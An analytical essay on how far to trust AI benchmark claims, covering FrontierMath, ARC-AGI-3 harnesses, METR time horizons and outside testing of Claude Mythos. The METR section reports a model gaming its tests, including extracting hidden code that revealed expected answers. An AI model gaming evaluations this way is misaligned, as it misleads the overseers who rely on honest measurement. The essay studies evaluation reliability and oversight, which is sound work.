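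The original 300 problems make up Tiers 1 to 3, which range from hard undergraduate work to early doctoral research. In mid-2025 Epoch added 50 harder ones as Tier 4. According to henry (2026), in the Chinese outlet QbitAI's article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, professors and postdocs wrote most of these by spending a few weeks on a small research project and condensing the result into one checkable question. Epoch once suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

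### Who paid, and who could see the answers

The first four versions of Epoch's paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, posted on the day o3 was announced, thanked the company for its support. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had never heard about the funding. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not even to email about the problems, so most assumed that no AI company would see their work.

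Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in the comments and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly and received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch hadn't done so consistently.

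Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters found this inadequate, and one contributing mathematician doubted that anyone could check even a written promise. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing many versions of a model during development and keeping whichever scores best. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

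Picking the best score from many versions wouldn't have gained OpenAI much through luck alone. If a model's true score is 20%, its score on 180 problems typically varies by about 3 percentage points either way. The best score among 27 equally good versions (the number Meta tried on LMArena) would then be about 6 points too high on average, and probably less, because the versions are all tested on the same problems and their luck is partly shared. But repeated testing can also steer researchers toward methods that suit these particular problems, which this calculation doesn't cover.

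Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he personally thought the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about internal results. The claim about incentives is hard to accept, because OpenAI had just used the score to promote a model. Glazer was more careful when he gave Epoch's official position on OpenAI's results: "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete."

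### Why Epoch measured 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch's own test. The released o3 was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which documents its methods, adds that the results might also differ because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in late November 2024, and Epoch used a later set of 290.

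The change of problems could explain a lot of the gap, but probably not all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If the later set included those 180 and o3 solved none of the others, it would still have scored about 16% (45/290). Epoch had also made ten problems public and left them out of its test. If o3 had solved all ten in December, its score would fall to 12%.

Computing limits probably mattered too. In November 2025, Epoch made the limit on how much text a model could produce per problem ten times larger, because models were increasingly reaching it.

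So both numbers could be accurate. The 10% figure was more useful to someone deciding whether to buy o3, while the 25% figure may have been closer to what the best AI could do at any price, which is what many forecasters want to know. The evidence didn't justify concluding from the gap that OpenAI had cheated, or assuming that customers would get the model that scored 25%.

### Testing models on answers OpenAI never saw

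The hold-out set, the part of the benchmark whose solutions OpenAI can't see, gives a way to look for cheating. A model that has learned the answers should do better on the problems OpenAI has solutions for. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the split for the version then in use. OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. It had never seen the other 20 Tier 4 problems at all. Epoch published these comparisons, with the figures for GPT-5 Pro coming from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*:

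| Model | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4 the models did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, and Epoch concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting." That is a fair description, but the test is weaker than it looks. Seeing the solutions can't make a model worse, so the hidden problems were probably easier, or the models were lucky. If the hidden problems were easier, that could mask some benefit from access. On Tiers 1 to 3 the models did better on the problems OpenAI had seen. Epoch says this gap isn't statistically significant, but with only 53 hidden problems, the true advantage could be anywhere from nothing to about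 25 points. A better test would compare these gaps with the gaps for models from Google or Anthropic, which had no access to either group of problems.

Mistakes in the benchmark are another clue. According to henry, OpenAI noticed more of them during testing than expected. Epoch then ran its own audit, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians reviewed them. The corrected version, released in June 2026, fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped 12, a total of 42%.

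Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the revision raised scores for other companies' models as well as OpenAI's and left the rankings broadly similar. This makes it less suspicious that OpenAI, which had the answers, prompted the revision. A model that had memorized the old answer key would have repeated its mistakes and lost points when Epoch corrected them, so if OpenAI's models had relied heavily on memorized answers, they should have fallen behind their rivals. The errors also mean that both of o3's scores probably understate what it could do, since a wrong answer key usually lowers a model's score.

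### The last problem in Tier 4

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which works out to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI ran this test itself. Later that month Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models, because Astra had solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Some model had already solved the problem that Astra missed in OpenAI's run. Pantone, who wrote the newly solved problem, said that this time the solution was close to his own.

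A competitor's results are the strongest evidence that such scores don't depend on access to the problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% according to OpenAI's table and 90.2% according to henry. Both figures are higher than the 83.0% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, even though Anthropic never had the problems. A skeptic who thought in 2025 that AI could do well on FrontierMath only by seeing the answers should have dropped that idea.

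An AI model can saturate Tier 4 and still be unable to do most mathematical research. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested models on 68 problems that mathematicians hadn't solved, so there were no answers to leak. The models had to write complete proofs that a computer could verify, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

None of this settles whether the December 2024 score was sound. OpenAI never released that version of o3, so outsiders can't run it on the hidden problems. OpenAI's later good behavior is only weak evidence about its earlier behavior, because after January 2025 the company knew that Epoch would be checking its models against answers OpenAI didn't have.

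The uncertainty about o3's 25% score matters less for timelines than might be expected from the dispute. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 in Epoch's own test. So even if the 25% was badly inflated, forecasters who believed it were less than a year too early about when AI would reach that level.

### Independence as a separate variable from trust

Many readers gave OpenAI's claim extra weight because an outside group had written the test and supposedly kept it secret. Learning about the funding gave them reason to doubt how separate the two organizations were, even if they still thought everyone at Epoch was honest. Disagreement about independence can polarize people on its own.

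*Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* (Young, Madsen and de-Wit, 2024) tested this in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. The 351 British participants read four short reports about a politician accused of something like tax evasion or bullying staff. In each report, three commentators thought the politician was guilty and three thought he was innocent. One trio was described as having very similar information sources, ideologies and backgrounds, and the other as having very different ones. Participants rated the chance of guilt from 0 to 100 at the start and again after reading each trio's views.

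A trio with different backgrounds moved people an average of 9.3 points toward its opinion, compared with 3.9 points for a trio with similar backgrounds. With otherwise identical testimony, belief in guilt rose by 2.9 points overall when the trio arguing for innocence had more similar backgrounds, and fell by 8.0 points when the trio arguing for guilt did.

The researchers told participants which trio was more alike instead of letting them judge independence themselves. Each participant saw it both ways in different reports, so the study shows that disagreement about independence would polarize people, but it didn't observe people who actually disagreed. Young and colleagues acknowledge that people may not think about independence unless prompted. They also chose scandals as the subject because a pilot study about government policies had found smaller effects.

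Their model extends Bovens and Hartmann's, and it shows why independence isn't just another name for trust. Suppose a listener thinks that each speaker has a 50% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one says yes half the time. One yes then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Three speakers whose reliability is unrelated have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If a shared factor makes all three reliable or all three unreliable, the ratio is only 9:

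(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5³)/(0.5 × 0.5³) = 9

Suppose three speakers say yes and three say no. Someone who thinks only the yes speakers are independent has a likelihood ratio of 27/9, or 3, and goes from 50% to 75%. Someone who thinks only the no speakers are independent goes from 50% to 25%. They polarize even though they trust every individual speaker equally, which can't happen in Henderson and Gebharter's model.

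What people already believe can also affect how independent a group seems. In the same model, suppose a listener starts with a 50% chance that the three speakers share a common factor, and all three say the claim is true. Her estimate that they share one rises to 67% if she had given the claim a 10% chance, but only to 57% if she had given it a 90% chance. So when a company and its evaluator agree that AI is advancing quickly, a forecaster who doubts it could reasonably suspect that the two are too close.

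Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025), in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence*, surveyed 507 people in the UK and 300 in the US. Supporters of each major party saw their own side as more independent than the other, by more than 0.8 standard deviations on average. Those who saw the biggest difference also had the most polarized beliefs, but a survey can't show which came first.

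### When the company pays its evaluator

Suppose a company says its model can do the month of engineering work, and an evaluator that it pays agrees. Two academics who often write together say it can't. Clara and David both start at 30%, and both give each of the four sources a 50% chance of being reliable, as in the last example. Clara thinks the evaluator reached its own conclusion, but that one academic is repeating the other. Her ratio is 9/3, so she rises to 56%. David thinks the evaluator is repeating the company and that the academics worked separately. His ratio is 3/9, so he drops to 12.5%. To settle their disagreement, someone would have to find out which sources had done their own testing.

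OpenAI ran the test that produced o3's 25% score. Epoch wrote the problems but took no part in that test, so a reader who counted the claim as having two sources, a company and an independent evaluator, should have counted one. Epoch measured o3 separately and got 10%, a result unfavorable to OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. Suppose David thought there was a 50% chance that Epoch was under OpenAI's influence. He also thought Epoch would publish such a low score 10% of the time if it was under that influence and 50% of the time if it was not. After seeing Epoch's score, he should lower the chance of influence to about 17%.

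Payment may be a smaller problem than control over the data. One commenter on the LessWrong post roughly estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Support us* lists gifts from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, with no confidentiality agreement, and Epoch published a Tier 4 score of 2%. But Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems OpenAI commissioned, so other evaluators can't repeat Epoch's tests unless OpenAI agrees.

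## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, several scores

No outsider could repeat OpenAI's test of o3, so anyone who doubted the 25% score could suspect that the test was faulty. There is less reason to suspect this of GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the model itself. It published two scores on launch day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and reporters and commentators differed in which they emphasized. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the lower score, while Willison called the higher one Astra's most impressive result and added the lower one as a caveat.

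### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has several levels. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. For each level it completes,

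level score = (human actions/model's actions)²

The human action count is roughly the median among testers who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as that gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

A score of 100% is a higher standard than it sounds, because the baseline leaves out people who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The best AI model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March.

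### What each harness lets the model remember

Most leading models reason in private text before they answer. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards this reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction, which summarizes the older parts of a long session.

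OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness then in use. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI turned on both memory features, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

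ARC Prize tested Astra on a separate, semi-private set of games at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both well-known figures are the best of six runs. Choosing the best run hardly matters for the adapter, whose worst run scored 96.7%, well above the best run with the Standard harness. The table also suggests an innocent explanation for one of the changes that Forlini found in OpenAI's launch figures. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort run, so OpenAI probably just replaced that score with the best run's.

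### Which score to use

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and put that figure in a table beside 7.8% for Sol. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol ran with the Standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. With the same harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points, which is still a very large improvement but smaller than the 92-point gap in OpenAI's table.

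According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It also thinks neither score shows that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

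The reason to prefer 62.7% is the worry that a harness can contain human intelligence that the model lacks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of harnesses that researchers built around three public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different game. At the time, ARC Prize planned to keep all such harnesses off its official leaderboard.

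However, OpenAI's memory features aren't tailored to these games in the same way. OpenAI says it uses them in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and any developer can turn them on. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products, as they had already done with step-by-step reasoning. Human testers could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

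So 99.9% seems the better guide to what customers can get Astra to do in games like these, and 62.7% the better basis for comparing it with other companies' models. Even that comparison isn't perfectly neutral, because OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, and a harness that deletes it may hurt them more than a rival's models. Rivals can gain from better harnesses too. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

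### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A single set of test runs can also produce several scores if people disagree about what counts as success. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarizes a model's ability with a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

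success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls. The 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which a model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this horizon isn't how long the model itself can keep running.

The estimate becomes fragile when a model succeeds at nearly every task. Suppose k is 1 and the longest tasks in the set take people 10 hours. A model that completes half of these tasks has a horizon of 10 hours, one that completes 96% has a horizon of 240 hours, and one that completes 98% has a horizon of 490 hours. Going from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the estimate, and no task in the set is long enough to check it.

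METR tested Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
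|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top row follows METR's standard rule, which makes sense if the aim is to measure honest work. But the rule may underrate a model that cheated on tasks it could have done properly, and it depends on METR catching the cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It probably also overstates the model's ability, if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and it treats breaking a test as equivalent to doing the job.

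METR called none of Sol's three estimates a robust measurement. Its time horizons are imprecise even in less problematic cases. For OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. But Sol's three estimates differ mainly because of how the runs were scored, and collecting more runs wouldn't settle how to score them.

The choice between 11.3 and 270 hours has a large effect on a timeline. If a forecaster assumes that horizons double every four months, the difference equals about 18 months of progress. The lower figure would also mean that Sol was not a leap. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

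METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so readers who rely on the conclusion still need some trust in OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

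### How much test setup matters elsewhere

The harness often has a large effect on scores in tests where a model has to take many steps. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark because *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found it increasingly contaminated.

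The company that runs the model for the tester can affect the score even more, especially for open models, which many companies offer. Epoch ran several open models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 science questions. Some providers cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch scored as wrong answers for this experiment. On another benchmark, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and a standard one. If an outsider gets a lower score than a developer published, the cause may therefore be the provider or interface rather than dishonest reporting. On GPQA Diamond, where the setup is simple, Epoch found that developers' published scores matched independent runs.

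Chance also accounts for some of the variation. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model's success rate on 15 tasks varied by as much as 27 points across several harnesses. But when the researchers repeated one test with nothing changed, the result moved by 13 points, or two tasks.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, thinks benchmarks are still useful. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning." In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that a model's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on the next, but that the ranking of models often carries over. His main evidence comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When researchers trained the leading ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot,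 a very different dataset they had built from messy web data, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Evidence is mixed on whether changing the harness changes how today's models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks with three harness arrangements, and the models ranked in the same order under all three. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings agree across harnesses, and its estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example in which adding one search tool reversed the order of two models.

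Rankings probably hold up best when the models are far apart. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across harnesses and 16.8 points across models. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's lead over Sol is large enough that their order isn't in doubt. But that clear order doesn't carry over to every test. OpenAI's own launch table shows the two models nearly tied, at 61.2 and 60.9, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests.

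Hardt's argument is also of limited help with timelines. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do most intellectual work needs to know how far the best model is from that level, but a ranking shows only which model is ahead.

### Same figures, different forecasts

Suppose Clara and David both give a 30% chance that AI will do most intellectual work by 2030. Before Astra's launch, they agree on how likely various scores would be, provided the test measures the ability that matters:

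| Score on the relevant test | If the forecast is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% to 89% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Below 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both then accept ARC Prize's two figures. Clara thinks AI will do most jobs with whatever memory features its developers provide, so she uses only the 99.9% score. Her likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, which raises her forecast from 30% to 52%. David thinks an AI that can replace people has to manage without such features, so he uses 62.7%. His ratio is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, which lowers his forecast from 30% to 24%.

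David's forecast drops only because he expected a higher score. If he had expected something close to Opus 5's 30.2%, the 62.7% score would have raised his forecast too. With a ratio of 1.5, it would have risen to 39%, still 13 points below Clara's.

Both trust OpenAI and would answer any question about its honesty the same way. They disagree about which test is relevant, and that opinion determines what a given result means to each of them, as blood sugar does in the doctors' example. Another audit of the scores wouldn't resolve the disagreement, but researchers could help more by measuring which harness better predicts how models do at actual jobs.

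Trust can still influence which score people choose. David might prefer the Standard harness because he suspects that OpenAI tuned its own to the benchmark, despite the company's statement that the settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3." Or he might have noticed the mismatched comparison in OpenAI's table and chosen to ignore any figure the company promotes. In either case, his choice of score depends on how much he trusts OpenAI. He might even distrust ARC Prize because it accepts donations from AI labs, although it says donors have no influence over its tests. But ARC Prize published the 62.7% score on launch day, which an evaluator trying to please OpenAI would be unlikely to do.

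One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to see how David judges another company's harness. If he accepts Nvidia's harness as a fair test of Claude Opus 5 but rejects OpenAI's for Astra, and can't point to a relevant difference between them, his objection is probably to OpenAI. If he rejects both, he more likely disagrees with Clara about what to measure. Before the next launch, they could also write down which harness they will use and how they will count cheating. Anyone who switched to a different score after seeing the results would then have to explain why.

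## Claude Mythos Preview and its outside testers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at breaking into software that the company didn't plan to release it to the public. This claim is harder to judge than OpenAI's scores for Astra. OpenAI wanted high scores, so readers knew to suspect that they were inflated, but Anthropic's claim was both a boast and a warning.

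### The announcement and its terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities." Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, and warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe."

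Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws in their systems. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, with better safeguards. In June it launched Fable 5, a "Mythos-class" model for general use, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

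Outsiders could check only a little of this in April. Anthropic gave technical details for some of the flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the secret details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the details haven't changed since April. A match can show that Anthropic knew about a particular flaw then, but not that the flaw was serious or that an older model would have missed it.

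### Warning or advertising

Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which restricts Claude Mythos to security researchers, "sounds necessary to me." Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough."

Marcus thought the alarm was exaggerated. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He argued that Anthropic had tested the model with a normal layer of protection switched off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He still took the demonstration as proof that regulation and security needed to improve.

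Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, noted that Mythos scored 83.1% on the security benchmark CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. To him this looked like "solid incremental progress more than a nightmarish leap." But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that Mythos had essentially saturated CyberGym, which left little room for the score to reflect a larger improvement.

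Holding the model back is better evidence than the warning alone, because it may have cost Anthropic money. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay that accuses commentators of taking the company at its word, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who noted when discussing the decision that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. With that much demand, Anthropic could presumably have sold a lot of access to its best model. But such fast growth might have left it short of computing power, in which case waiting would have cost it little. The restricted launch also put the model in front of some of the world's largest software buyers.

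### What the testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos that same month. Its main test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It didn't finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The simulated networks had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

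Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that AISI's report "backs up Anthropic's claims," while Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, thought the jury was "still out." Both trusted AISI's results, but they disagreed about how much the test covered because Quinn gave more weight to what AISI couldn't determine.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities" within a month of its launch. Epoch AI instead attributes the May results to a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received on April 7, which it distinguishes from a weaker early version. If that is right, AISI's first test underrated a model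 that partners already had. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on the first simulation is also weak evidence of improvement by itself. Two versions with the same 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes over ten attempts each about a quarter of the time.

METR also tested an early version during a limited period in March. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

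Marcus's second article, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, criticized the alarm this caused online. He assumed for the sake of argument that METR had made its graph carefully. He objected that 50% success is "a low bar" and that the tasks involve only software, so they are weak evidence about general intelligence. He agreed that Mythos was "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors." METR also cautions on its page that its tasks are tidier than real jobs. On reliability, it replies that horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher success levels.

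Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is more hostile. It objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. A reader persuaded by these objections would give METR's figure less weight without suspecting that any company had influenced it.

The outside tests support some of the claims in Anthropic's announcement much better than others. AISI's results support the claim that Mythos can carry out long attacks, at least on weakly defended networks. METR's estimate supports Anthropic's statement that the model is very good at programming in general. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit flaws it has been told about.

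The evidence is less clear on whether Mythos is much better than older models at finding unknown flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security startup, says that even small open models recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. But AISLE has its own product to sell, and recognizing a flaw in selected code is easier than finding it in an entire program. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

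None of the tests could show how much damage a public release would have done, and they provide little evidence about how soon AI will do most intellectual work. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi describes an analysis by Ramez Naam that put Mythos well above the trend for Anthropic's models but not above the industry trend, because Claude had been behind OpenAI's models. Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether that analysis was meaningful. A forecaster could therefore take the security warning seriously without changing her timeline.

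### What the testers depend on

Companies decide whether AISI sees a model before release. Britain hadn't made such testing compulsory by August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although it reportedly gave comparable US organizations access. The company hadn't explained why, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth." Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not get either company's next models. Governments also influence who gets access. RUSI describes a US executive order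 that envisages companies voluntarily letting the US government preview models before any other trusted partner.

METR also depends on the companies. METR's *Featured Research* lists 15 model evaluations, of which 12 are marked as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three were all of Chinese models that anyone could download. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. METR tested Mythos in March and added the result to its public chart on May 8.

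Outsiders can't tell how many tests they never hear about. When asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access, a minister replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary," according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Both policies protect access, but they make it hard for readers to infer anything from a missing report. With antidepressants, a missing report usually meant a failed trial, whereas a missing AISI report on a model could mean a bad result, a political dispute or no test at all.

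Money is a smaller concern. METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts none from AI companies and now also refuses them from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free computing from the companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." AISI is one of METR's donors, and both relied on Anthropic for access to Mythos, so their results aren't quite independent confirmations.

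Companies' influence over publication varies by project. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR sent the four participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week ahead "as a notice rather than a request for approval." But the companies could redact confidential details, and METR admits that its need for good relationships affected which redactions it contested. AISI's post on Mythos reports the number of attempts and the computing budget, but not the terms of access or whether Anthropic saw a draft.

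A company that only chooses which models to submit to outside testers can keep some tests from taking place, but the published results can still be accurate. If it can also change what the testers write, readers have reason to doubt those results.

### What a confirmation is worth to a skeptic

An outside test should help Clara and David agree, because neither has to take Anthropic's word. Suppose the claim is that Mythos is a large advance in attacking networks, and both initially give it a 30% probability. Each trusts Anthropic as much as they trusted the company in the engineering example, so its announcement raises Clara's probability to 70% and David's to 32.5%.

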